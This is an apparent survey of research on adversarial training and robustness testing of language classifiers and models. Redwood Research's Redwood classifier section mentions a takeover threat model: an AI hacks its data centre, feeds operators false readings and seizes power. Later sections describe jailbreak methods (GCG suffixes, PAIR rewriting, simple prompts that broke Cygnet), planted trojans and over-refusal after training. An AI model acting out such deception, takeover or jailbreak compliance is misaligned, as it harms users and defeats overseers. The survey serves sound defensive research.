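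The labels were also less precise than the test required. Two labellers disagreed on 391 of the random snippets, nearly 200 times the number either classifier missed. Between them, the four classifiers missed only four different snippets, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk. Labellers could not answer "Unsure" on the test data because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels. At failure rates this low, the count depends as much on how people label ambiguous sentences as on the classifier.

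### A blatant miss

In September 2022 Redwood Research published a more critical assessment and said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, had used the rewriting tool to look for obvious injuries that the classifier missed, and had found one in about 40 minutes. The passage opens with a couple quietly enjoying some flowers, continues with "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and then lists patrol vehicles, watercraft and secret movements. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below even its very strict threshold.

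The Astral Codex Ten post prints several other examples, including a love scene in which someone is stabbed in the face, which the classifier scored at 0.03%. The post suggests that many of them open gently, add a few words of extreme violence, and then switch to text from an unrelated genre such as search-engine spam.

These examples weaken the timing results. The 26-minute average mostly reflects the time contractors took to find indirect or doubtful injuries. Nobody timed repeated searches for blatant injuries against both the baseline and the final classifier, so the project does not show whether adversarial training made the worst failures harder to find.

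Redwood also found that the classifier had not fitted its adversarial data well. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the validation set's tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most such rewrites injurious. At the strict threshold of about 0.2%, it caught most of them. Training had apparently raised their scores just enough to cross the strict threshold, while the classifier still gave injury a low probability.

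This fits Redwood's main suspicion, that much of the gain came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs" of the attacks. Rewrites made with the tool often contain out-of-place words, and a classifier could learn to flag such text without getting any better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The stable false positive rate on ordinary fiction is compatible with this, because ordinary fiction seldom resembles these rewrites.

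Redwood suspected this but did not test it directly. One test would be to rewrite harmless scenes in the same strange style. If the classifier flagged these as often as the rewrites containing injuries, it would have learned the style. Flagging mainly the rewrites with injuries would mean it had learned something about injury, even if its scores reflected this only weakly.

### Why the training fell short

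Redwood Research partly blamed its own instructions. It had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury doubtful. In a typical example, a woman who has just slit someone's throat with some difficulty says that a companion "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that he had slit a throat the day before.

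Labellers had trouble agreeing on such cases, and disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of the random ones. Such cases also don't include blatant injuries, such as exploding eyes. Redwood thought it would have had a better chance of removing the worst failures if it had rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant ones.

Ziegler said on AXRP that the definition of injury was so broad that the test was full of ambiguous cases. He wished the team had trained the classifier on a wide definition and tested it on a narrower one. The classifier could then make some mistakes at the edge of the wider category and still catch everything in the narrower one.

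Another likely cause was that the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the writers, had looked for people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and patience. The writers' first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed, but two others worked. A writer could say what had to happen to prevent an injury and then say that it did not happen, or could describe an injury poetically, as with "wine-colored wetness" leaving a man's body. The writers then explored variations on both.

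In Wallace and colleagues' twenty rounds, daily retraining led to more varied examples, which supports this explanation. Redwood expected frequent retraining to also reduce the classifier's reliance on telltale signs. Once the classifier catches everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to write passages that look like ordinary fiction, and the classifier can then improve only by recognising the injuries in them.

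The classifier may also have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Showing it those examples three to five times as often had almost no effect, so the larger number of ordinary snippets was probably not the problem. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do substantially better, but they thought their situation would be much the same, because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

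In a comment on Redwood Research's reassessment, Quintin Pope tested this by giving the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 answered wrongly when he asked directly whether the passage contained violence or injury. When he told it to move through the text step by step, it judged the sentences one at a time and identified the injury, though the more usual instruction to "think step by step" often led to confused reasoning. GPT-3 could evidently recognise the injury but did not always use that ability, much as BERT seems to have learned some of the grammar it failed to apply on HANS.

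Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had found the passage by attacking Redwood's classifier in particular. He thought the new model should be judged by how easily someone could find a new failure by attacking it with the same tools. Pope pointed out that the passage had also fooled GPT-3 when it answered directly, so the reasoning had made a difference. But he agreed that it would be interesting to attack a classifier that reasons.

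Such an attack would need different tools, because Redwood's tool ranks replacement words by their effect on a single score, while a model that reasons in text ends with a yes or a no. Pope suggested running the model several times and flagging the passage if enough of the runs found an injury, which would give a rough score and an adjustable threshold. Neither he nor Thomas reported trying this. Their exchange shows that reasoning helped with one passage, but not how robust the resulting classifier would be.

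### Failures of understanding and competent failures

Redwood's last explanation was that the task tested both how well the model understood stories and whether it had learned what to avoid. A classifier that cannot follow a scene will miss an injury in it even if it has learned to flag injuries. A bigger model would have scored better mainly because it understood more, and Redwood thought this would have taught Redwood little about how to align a powerful system.

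It was more concerned about catastrophes that require skill and so don't happen by accident. Its example is an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs, shows the operators false readings so that all seems well, and then takes power from people. Ziegler said on AXRP that such failures would become more dangerous as AI improves.

Redwood saw a reason for optimism in the idea that a system capable enough to cause such a catastrophe should also be able to avoid it, since it only has to refrain. This assumes that training can give the system the right incentives, and one reader asked what those would be.

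To study competent failures in fiction, Redwood proposed counting only vividly described injuries and fine-tuning the story generator itself instead of filtering its output. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because it would be unlikely to describe an injury vividly by chance. A generator that did fail must have learned how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing them.

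The narrower task would be a cleaner test of whether training can remove a behaviour, but a poorer test of whether a model has learned the everyday concept of injury. It leaves out cases like the father in the afterlife and the timer that runs out, where the model has to infer that someone was hurt. For a developer who needs a filter, missing these cases is a failure whatever the cause.

Redwood Research concluded that its classifier was not adversarially robust. It did not think this showed that adversarial training was ineffective, because its own choices could explain the poor result. It took the project as evidence that a team shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes", and as very little evidence about what better execution on an easier task would achieve.

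The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program can check, which would let it run many more rounds without waiting for contractors. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, Ziegler had suggested one such task, deciding whether every bracket in a string has a partner. Redwood hoped to learn, among other things, how far training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones.

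## 2020 to 2023: tests that leave out whole kinds of failure

Redwood Research had no test that could show whether its classifier had learned to recognise injuries or only its attackers' style. From 2020, researchers working on simpler tasks built tests better suited to this question. Some tests used examples just on either side of a category boundary. Others grouped examples by the ability they require, so a tester could withhold a whole group from training, much as McCoy and colleagues had withheld subcases of a single shortcut.

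### Examples on both sides of the boundary

Vidgen and colleagues had trained their hate speech classifier partly on contrast sets, in which small edits reverse the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets to test models on ten existing datasets. In one dataset, the model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One original sentence describes two chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false.

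Formally, a contrast set around an input *x* with correct label *y* is a sample from its neighbourhood:

$$C(x)\subseteq\{(x',y')\;:\;d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two inputs, and the sampled inputs usually have a label *y′* that differs from *y*. Gardner and colleagues let experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, judge which edits were small, and didn't try to define *d* for sentences.

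The edits leave most of the wording alone, so any accidental clue in the original remains and still points to the old answer. A model that relies on the clue will get the original right and the edit wrong. The main score is therefore consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right. On pairs with two possible labels, a model that never changes its answer has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero.

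| Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is this sentence true of the two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which word does this phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores are not comparable between tasks, because each film review has one edit while the yes-or-no questions have almost five per set. The last row is the most surprising. The phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The tested program got 95.7% of such links right on a standard collection of English sentences, yet it almost never changed its answer when the end of the phrase changed.

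When the researchers tested each other on film reviews, they scored almost as well on the edited items (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%), so the edited items were not simply harder. They wrote the edits without looking at a model's answers, to avoid fitting the test to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes.

A low score on a contrast set shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near those items. A high score is weaker evidence that the boundary is right, since a few edits cannot cover everything near an item. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power", and it applies to every test in this section.

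### Training on edited pairs

If edited pairs expose shortcuts, training on those pairs might remove them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this with sentence pairs from SNLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Workers rewrote either the first or the second sentence to give the pair each of the other two labels, making four edits per pair. *PairCFR* (2024), a later study that trains on the same data, reports 9,064 edits of 2,266 original pairs.

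The edits did make one shortcut less useful, guessing the label from the second sentence alone, because the same second sentence now appeared with different labels. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 69% on SNLI after ordinary training and 44% after training on the originals and edits together.

For models that saw both sentences, accuracy depended heavily on which edits they had trained on:

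| Training pairs | Originals | Edited first sentences | Edited second sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 with edited first sentences | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited second sentences | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the mixture instead of the same number of ordinary pairs raised accuracy on edited first sentences by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary pairs by about 4. But training on edits of the second sentence barely improved accuracy on edits of the first. The score was 47.4, less than 3 points above that of a model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The workers and the task were the same for both kinds of edit, and only the position of the edit differed.

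All the edited test items came from the same exercise as the training edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested generalisation beyond that exercise in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on the edited data did no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. Huang and colleagues concluded that collecting edits through standard crowdsourcing does not seem to be an effective way to build training data.

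In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) attribute the mixed results to a lack of variety in the edits. A model learns to use the features the editors changed but may neglect other reliable features they left alone. If editors turned every injury into a harmless scene by changing "nicked" to "missed", a classifier could learn those two verbs and little else about injuries.

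A result from sentiment analysis fits this explanation. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, looser edits to reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on the edited reviews improved accuracy both on reviews from the original source and on data from elsewhere, and in some settings it worked better than training on people's minimal edits. This suggests that edits need to be varied as well as flip the label, though it does not settle the dispute about SNLI, which is a different task.

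### One ability at a time

Contrast sets follow whatever happens to be in an existing test. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software testing, starts from a list of abilities instead, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. For each ability, the tester writes up to three types of test. These are examples from sentiment analysis, with the failure rates of a commercial model from Google in late 2019:

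| Test type | Requirement | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The answer matches a known label | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | The answer stays the same after an irrelevant change | A tweet mentions Canada instead of Cuba | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | The answer moves only in the expected direction | Adding "You are lame" must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

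Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare a model's answers with each other. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of cases. One template generates every combination of a negation, a positive verb and a noun, which helps catch a model that can handle "didn't" but not "can't say I".

Accuracy on ordinary test data was a poor predictor of these failures. BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8% on a standard set of film reviews, but on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

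The tests can contain mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that RoBERTa failed every case that asked whether pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" mean the same thing. Luz de Araujo and Roth later found that the public version of the test suite wrongly labelled such pairs as duplicates. Some of the answers counted as failures may therefore have been correct.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used the same approach for a single category with a contested boundary. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases for 29 functionalities in 11 classes. Eighteen functionalities cover forms of hate, such as threats and slurs, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles hate. Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one.

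One functionality is negated hate, as in "No Muslim deserves to die". In December 2020, Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, classified only 3.8% of these cases correctly, although it caught every direct threat. It also flagged most sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. A second commercial tool, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of the negated cases right, but only because it let almost everything through. It caught 9% of the hateful cases. Testing only hateful cases or only non-hateful ones would therefore have missed one tool's failures.

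Training data caused at least some of these weaknesses. Röttger and colleagues compared two copies of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. One got 20.6% of neutral sentences about protected groups right, and the other got 58.7%.

HateCheck can also serve as an outside test of adversarial training. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) fine-tuned a hate speech classifier on 150 machine-written adversarial examples. With the best of four methods, the classifier's F1 score on HateCheck rose from 55.0 to 56.7. The researchers considered this gain promising for so few examples, but the overall score doesn't show whether the classifier improved on forms of hate that were missing from those examples.

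### Training on part of a test suite

Luz de Araujo and Roth designed a procedure called BELUGA to measure exactly that. In an earlier study of HateCheck, they had found that training on some test cases helped hate speech classifiers with others from the same class but not with other classes. BELUGA extends the experiment to CheckList's suites for three tasks: sentiment analysis, deciding whether two questions are paraphrases, and reading comprehension. It works like this:

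1. Split the cases of every functionality into training, validation and test portions.
2. Fine-tune a model on the training cases of all functionalities, and score it on new cases of the same functionalities.
3. Start again with one functionality left out of training, and score the model on that functionality alone. Repeat until each one has had its turn.
4. Do the same with whole classes, such as negation, and then with each of CheckList's three test types.

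The pass rate of a functionality *F* is the share of its test cases in which the model behaves as expected:

$$s_F=\frac{1}{|F_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{t\in F_{\text{test}}} b_t$$

Here *b* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The suite score *s*_T is the average of these pass rates, so a functionality with few cases counts as much as one with thousands. The final score, G, is the harmonic mean of the suite score and the model's score *s*_ord on ordinary test data:

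$$G=\frac{2\,s_T\,s_{\text{ord}}}{s_T+s_{\text{ord}}}$$

Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT with eight training methods, including several designed to improve generalisation. They combined each method with three ways of using the suite, which gave 24 versions per task. The baseline is a model that has trained only on ordinary data. These are the average G scores:

| Task | Baseline | Untrained functionalities | Untrained classes | Untrained test types |
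|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 |
| Paraphrase | 74.70 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 |
| Reading | 67.58 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 |

Scores fall from left to right in every row, so transfer became harder as the untrained material became less like the training material. Only sentiment analysis improved clearly on untrained functionalities and classes. In reading comprehension, some of the 24 models had collapsed and pull the averages down, which makes training on the suite look very harmful.

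### Passing the suite with a useless answer

The worst collapses came from fine-tuning on the suite alone after ordinary training. With the standard training method, the reading model passed about 90% of new cases of functionalities it had trained on. On ordinary questions, however, only 3.82% of its answers exactly matched the correct ones, against 84.58% for the baseline. This gives

$$G=\frac{2\times 90\times 3.82}{90+3.82}\approx 7.33$$

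A simple average of the two scores would have been about 47, which would make a useless model look mediocre. The harmonic mean is low unless both scores are reasonably high.

Invariance tests take an ordinary question, add a typing error or change a name, and require the answer to stay the same. Some collapsed models passed these tests because they answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all, whatever the question was.

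The same models scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests, which have correct answers. Those tests use short template texts such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor", while the invariance tests and the ordinary questions use Wikipedia passages. The models could therefore answer the template questions correctly and give the useless answer whenever the passage looked like Wikipedia. Similarly, a sentiment model trained without any minimum functionality tests called 95% of film reviews negative, but almost none of the template sentences.

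Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning removed most of the collapse, because a constant answer is wrong on nearly every ordinary question. Across all tasks and methods, the average score on ordinary test data was 67.5 after fine-tuning on the suite alone. It was 88.0 when the models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary and suite data. For the eight models per task trained in this second way, the average G scores were:

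| Task | Baseline | New cases of trained functionalities | Untrained functionalities | Untrained classes | Untrained test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
| Paraphrase | 74.7 | 91.5 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Reading | 67.6 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 59.0 |

With the worst collapses excluded, scores on all three tasks rose 17 to 20 points on new cases of trained functionalities. For sentiment, about three quarters of the gain carried over to untrained functionalities and a third to untrained classes. For paraphrase, less than a quarter carried over to untrained functionalities, and for reading almost none did.

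Even the gains in sentiment analysis may overstate what the models learned about language. The ordinary data consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative, while much of the suite is about airlines and includes neutral sentences. Training on any part of the suite introduces the models to the new subject and label, which also helps them on the parts left out of training. As in Bartolo and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary test data came from the same source as the data mixed into training, so mixing may not help on data from other sources.

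Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on test suites with current methods. A developer who trains on a suite can no longer trust the score on it, and the scores on classes left out of training suggest that much of the improvement will not carry over to other kinds of failure.

### Looking for cases where two models disagree

BELUGA needs a finished suite, and someone has to think of the cases. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, describe CoDev, a system that helps people find the cases they would not have thought of. Its users each define a concept, meaning a set of inputs and the behaviour they want on them. One example is that mentioning a religion should not by itself make a sentence positive or negative. The system then works as follows:

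1. The user writes a few labelled examples of the concept.
2. A concept model trains on these examples alone, while the main model trains on the ordinary data and every concept so far.
3. GPT-3 writes new examples, guided by those on which the two models disagree most.
4. The user throws out examples that don't belong to the concept and labels the rest. At least one of the models was wrong about each disagreement, so every label corrects something.
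5. Both models retrain, and the loop continues until GPT-3 stops producing disagreements. The system then checks whether the main model still agrees with the models for earlier concepts.

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the idea with linear regression, where a model predicts *y* = θ · *x* and uses the smallest weights θ that fit its data. Suppose each input has three numbers and the concept covers inputs whose first two numbers are equal. From one example, (1, 1, 0) with label 2, the concept model learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The main model also trains on an ordinary example, (0, 1, 1) with label 2, and fits both examples with the weights (⅔, 4⁄3, ⅔).

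The two models agree on (1, 1, 0), but for (0, 0, 1) the concept model predicts 0 and the main model predicts ⅔. If the user labels this input 0, the main model's weights become (0, 2, 0). With this one label, the main model agrees with the concept model on every input the concept covers and still fits the ordinary example. More examples like the original one would not have changed the main model.

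In a more realistic test, the concept was product reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin". Khani and Ribeiro started with ten misleading examples, in which every battery review was positive and every skin review negative. They then added ten labelled examples in each of five rounds, with a separate, accurate model standing in for the user:

| Training | Reviews that follow the misleading pattern | All battery and skin reviews |
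|---|---|---|
| Main model at the start | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| More examples with the same pattern | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

More examples of the same kind strengthened the shortcut, as the 100 knife injuries did in the invented example. CoDev did well because GPT-3 soon wrote reviews that broke the pattern, and the stand-in user labelled them. This added the missing kinds of review to the training data, so the result is evidence that CoDev finds gaps, but not that a model can generalise across them.

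Khani and Ribeiro also measured whether teaching a model one concept made it worse at another. They compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier system that also uses GPT-3 to look for failures. For one pair of concepts that seemed likely to conflict, they labelled 50 sentences on which adding the second concept had changed the model's answer. Adding it with AdaTest's data made 24 correct answers wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones, while adding it with CoDev's data made 7 wrong and corrected 5. But CoDev started with AdaTest's data and added more, so part of its advantage may come from having more examples.

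A search for disagreements misses any error that the two models share. To reduce this risk, CoDev sometimes samples cases on which they agree, and a model for another concept may reveal the shared error. The search also depends on GPT-3 being able to reach the missing cases in small steps from the user's examples.

### Two tests from 2026

More recent tests apply similar ideas to general-purpose language models, which have no single category to learn. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tests how strong a change has to be before a model fails. The test changes 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, each at five levels. Six of the changes do not affect the correct answer. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should say so instead of giving a number.

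A language model wrote the altered problems, and automatic checks removed about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473. For most kinds of change, Golsefid set the level by measuring how much of the text had actually changed, because the writing model often produced a milder change than requested. The collapse point is the lowest level *k* at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems:

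$$\text{CP}=\min\{k:\text{acc}(L_k)<0.80\times\text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

The four models are all older than the best models of 2026. A dash means that the model did not collapse at any level:

| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Spelling errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
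| Extra background | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problem | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini scored 94% and 89% on the unaltered problems, but this gap does not show how differently they handle longer texts. The collapse point can also make a weak model look more robust to longer texts, because the threshold depends on the model's starting accuracy. The small model phi4-mini starts at 72%, so its accuracy has to fall below 58% to count as a collapse, while 78% is low enough for o4-mini.

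Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, tested whether a model's strange answers are isolated or part of a recurring pattern. They studied post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn the wrong cue for when to use that behaviour. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13.

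The search program SURF describes prompts by simple attributes, such as formal vocabulary or a request for a yes-or-no answer. One language model writes prompts with random combinations of these attributes, and another scores the tested model's responses for a chosen fault, such as wrongly contradicting the user. In the next round, SURF is more likely to choose attributes from the worst cases. It found faults in late-2025 versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all of which now have successors.

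A search that keeps only the worst of thousands of responses will find some flukes. To test whether the failures would recur with new responses and different wording, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and collected 100 responses to each rewording. In most of the nine searches they checked, the failure rate stayed in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. Because the prompts were selected for having caused failures, these rates do not measure how often users encounter the problem.

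A systematic failure can depend on small differences in wording, as Haiku's answers to an arithmetic question show. In 20 attempts at each wording, it was wrong every time on "Does 2+5 equal 7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never on "Would 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

Murray and colleagues traced a similar fault in Tülu 3 to the model's training data, which its developers have published. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. These examples covered only false claims, and Tülu 3 then also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained the model with added questions about real inventions, it rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

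### Deciding what counts as a different kind

Each of these tests depends on a decision about which failures belong together. In the paraphrase suite, for instance, one functionality covers pairs that mean the same, such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?". Another covers pairs that differ in meaning, such as "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". Both functionalities belong to the same class and use nearly identical templates. A model trained on only one of them tends to give the same answer on the other, which is wrong. It can do better when trained on neither. Leaving out the whole class is therefore the easier test on these cases, though it is intended as the harder one in BELUGA.

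How problems are grouped also affects what a score hides. Golsefid's unanswerable problems come in five kinds, and the four models noticed between 55% and 73% of them overall. Each model noticed at least 92% of the problems with missing information, but three noticed only 7% or 8% of those with an impossible premise. If Golsefid had treated all unanswerable problems as one kind, the models would have seemed moderately good at spotting them.

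Röttger and colleagues began with 59 candidate functionalities for HateCheck, then dropped those that needed context from outside the text and those where people disagreed about what is hateful. This excluded humour, which one interviewee called a matter of value judgement. A classifier could therefore pass every case in HateCheck and still be unreliable on hateful jokes.

Four people who tried CoDev began with clear cases, such as "Alice practices Islam daily", which the main model had wrongly classified as negative. After five to seven rounds, the remaining disagreements were so close to the concept's boundary that the users could no longer say which answer they wanted. More data could not have settled those cases, because the concept was not yet defined there.

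Testers still have to decide what counts as one kind of failure when a program does the grouping. SURF can combine only the attributes that a language model extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts, and someone has to describe the fault it should look for. Later audits of AI agents, which also keep some kinds of misbehaviour out of training, depend on a similar choice. Testers can at least choose their groups before training and publish the result for each one, so that others can regroup the cases.

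## 2024 to 2025: training against changes inside the model

CheckList, BELUGA and CoDev depend on people to think of failures, or at least to supply the examples that start a search. A program can search for failures automatically, but this is slow in text because it has to test one replacement word after another. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known automatic attack, appends a nonsense string to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculate that R2D2, an adversarial training method built on GCG, runs the model 2,565 times to produce one adversarial example.

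A faster search would still miss failures that nobody thought to look for. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper mentions Cygnet, a model he considered very robust. Within about a day of its release, testers used simple prompts to make it give instructions for Molotov cocktails. Casper wants to estimate and shrink the gap between the failures developers find and those they do not foresee.

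He borrows an idea from safety engineering. Engineers may design a building to bear five times the greatest load they expect. For a language model, the equivalent is withstanding a stress that no user could apply by typing, such as a direct change to the numbers the model computes while it processes text.

### Attacking a layer

A language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer produces are its activations. Casper and colleagues trained models against changes to the activations in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. "Latent" refers to these internal numbers. The method works like this:

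1. Choose a layer, run a training example through the model up to that layer, and record the activations.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find the small change to them that most increases the loss.
3. Clip the altered activations to the range found in the current batch of examples, so that the search is less likely to reach values that mean nothing to the model.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that it gives the correct answer despite the change.

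Let *E*(*x*) be the embeddings of a text *x*, *f* the part of the model between the embeddings and the chosen layer, and *g* the part after it. Latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(E(x_i))+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where ε limits the size of the change δ. Training against changes to the embeddings differs only in where δ enters:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(E(x_i)+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

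A later layer may be a better place to attack because models build more compressed and abstract representations as they process an input. In an injury classifier, the early layers mostly reflect which words are present, while a later layer might represent the fact that someone gets hurt, whatever the cause. If the attack weakens that signal in a stabbing scene, the model's internal state may resemble the one it has when it misses an injury from a gunshot or a fall. Training the model to answer "injury" anyway could then correct many failures at once, without anyone having to write examples of them.

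Many of the altered internal states do not correspond to any possible text. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the search can reach failures whose triggering inputs nobody has found. But the model may also learn to resist states that never occur in use.

The choice of layers gives the abstraction argument only limited support. In the language models, the best results came from relatively early layers, the third of 24 in one and the fourth of 32 in another. Representations this close to the embeddings should be among the least abstract. In the image model, the attack targeted a layer near the end.

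### Failures absent from training

Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden faults that a particular input sets off, to create failures they could keep out of training. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with latent changes, changes to the input (pixels or embeddings), or random changes to the activations. They repeated this with different limits on the size of the change because a more robust model is often less accurate on ordinary inputs. For each method, they drew a curve through the best trade-offs and measured how much the area under it grew.

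| Task | Failure absent from training | Extra improvement over changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 18 other types of attack | 68% |
| Classifying photographs | Planted patches | 68% |
| Classifying photographs | Planted natural features | 1.5% |
| Finding injuries | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Finding injuries | Planted mislabelled sentences | 1.0% |

The fourth row bears most directly on whether a model learned a concept. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Redwood Research's ordinary story snippets and tested it on attacks written by Redwood's contractors. Latent training helped most where ordinary and robust performance were about equally good, but it did not perform best everywhere, and an advantage of 1.1% is very small. The test also does not separate the attacks by kind of injury.

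On photographs, training against small pixel changes left most versions of the model more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks than before.

The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 to produce nonsense sentences after certain keywords, then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on other text. Training against latent changes worked better than training against embedding changes with one dataset and worse with another, although the nonsense sentences were the same. In some settings all three methods made the behaviour stronger.

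They also chose each layer by comparing ordinary and robust performance across layers, and for the injury classifier they made this comparison on the same experiment as the main result. A developer cannot choose a layer by its performance on failures that nobody has found yet, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues changed only the embeddings, but they aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer. Each token *v* in a harmful request receives its own small change:

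$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \ldots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_j\|\le\epsilon$$

Ten gradient steps make the harmful answer *ŷ* as likely as possible. The model then trains to minimise

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal *y* more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves good answers *y*ᵤ to ordinary requests *x*ᵤ. Without something like it, a model can learn to refuse everything. The training data contains seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.

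The method is called continuous adversarial training because embeddings, unlike words, can change by any amount. It took 234,000 passes through the model, compared with about 166 million for R2D2. A variant that needs no ordinary requests took about 553,000 passes, 299 times fewer than R2D2.

The main question was whether resistance to altered embeddings would carry over to attacks in text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 harmful requests with several attacks, including GCG and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. They also asked 40 harmless questions phrased in the same style. These are percentages before and after training:

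| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

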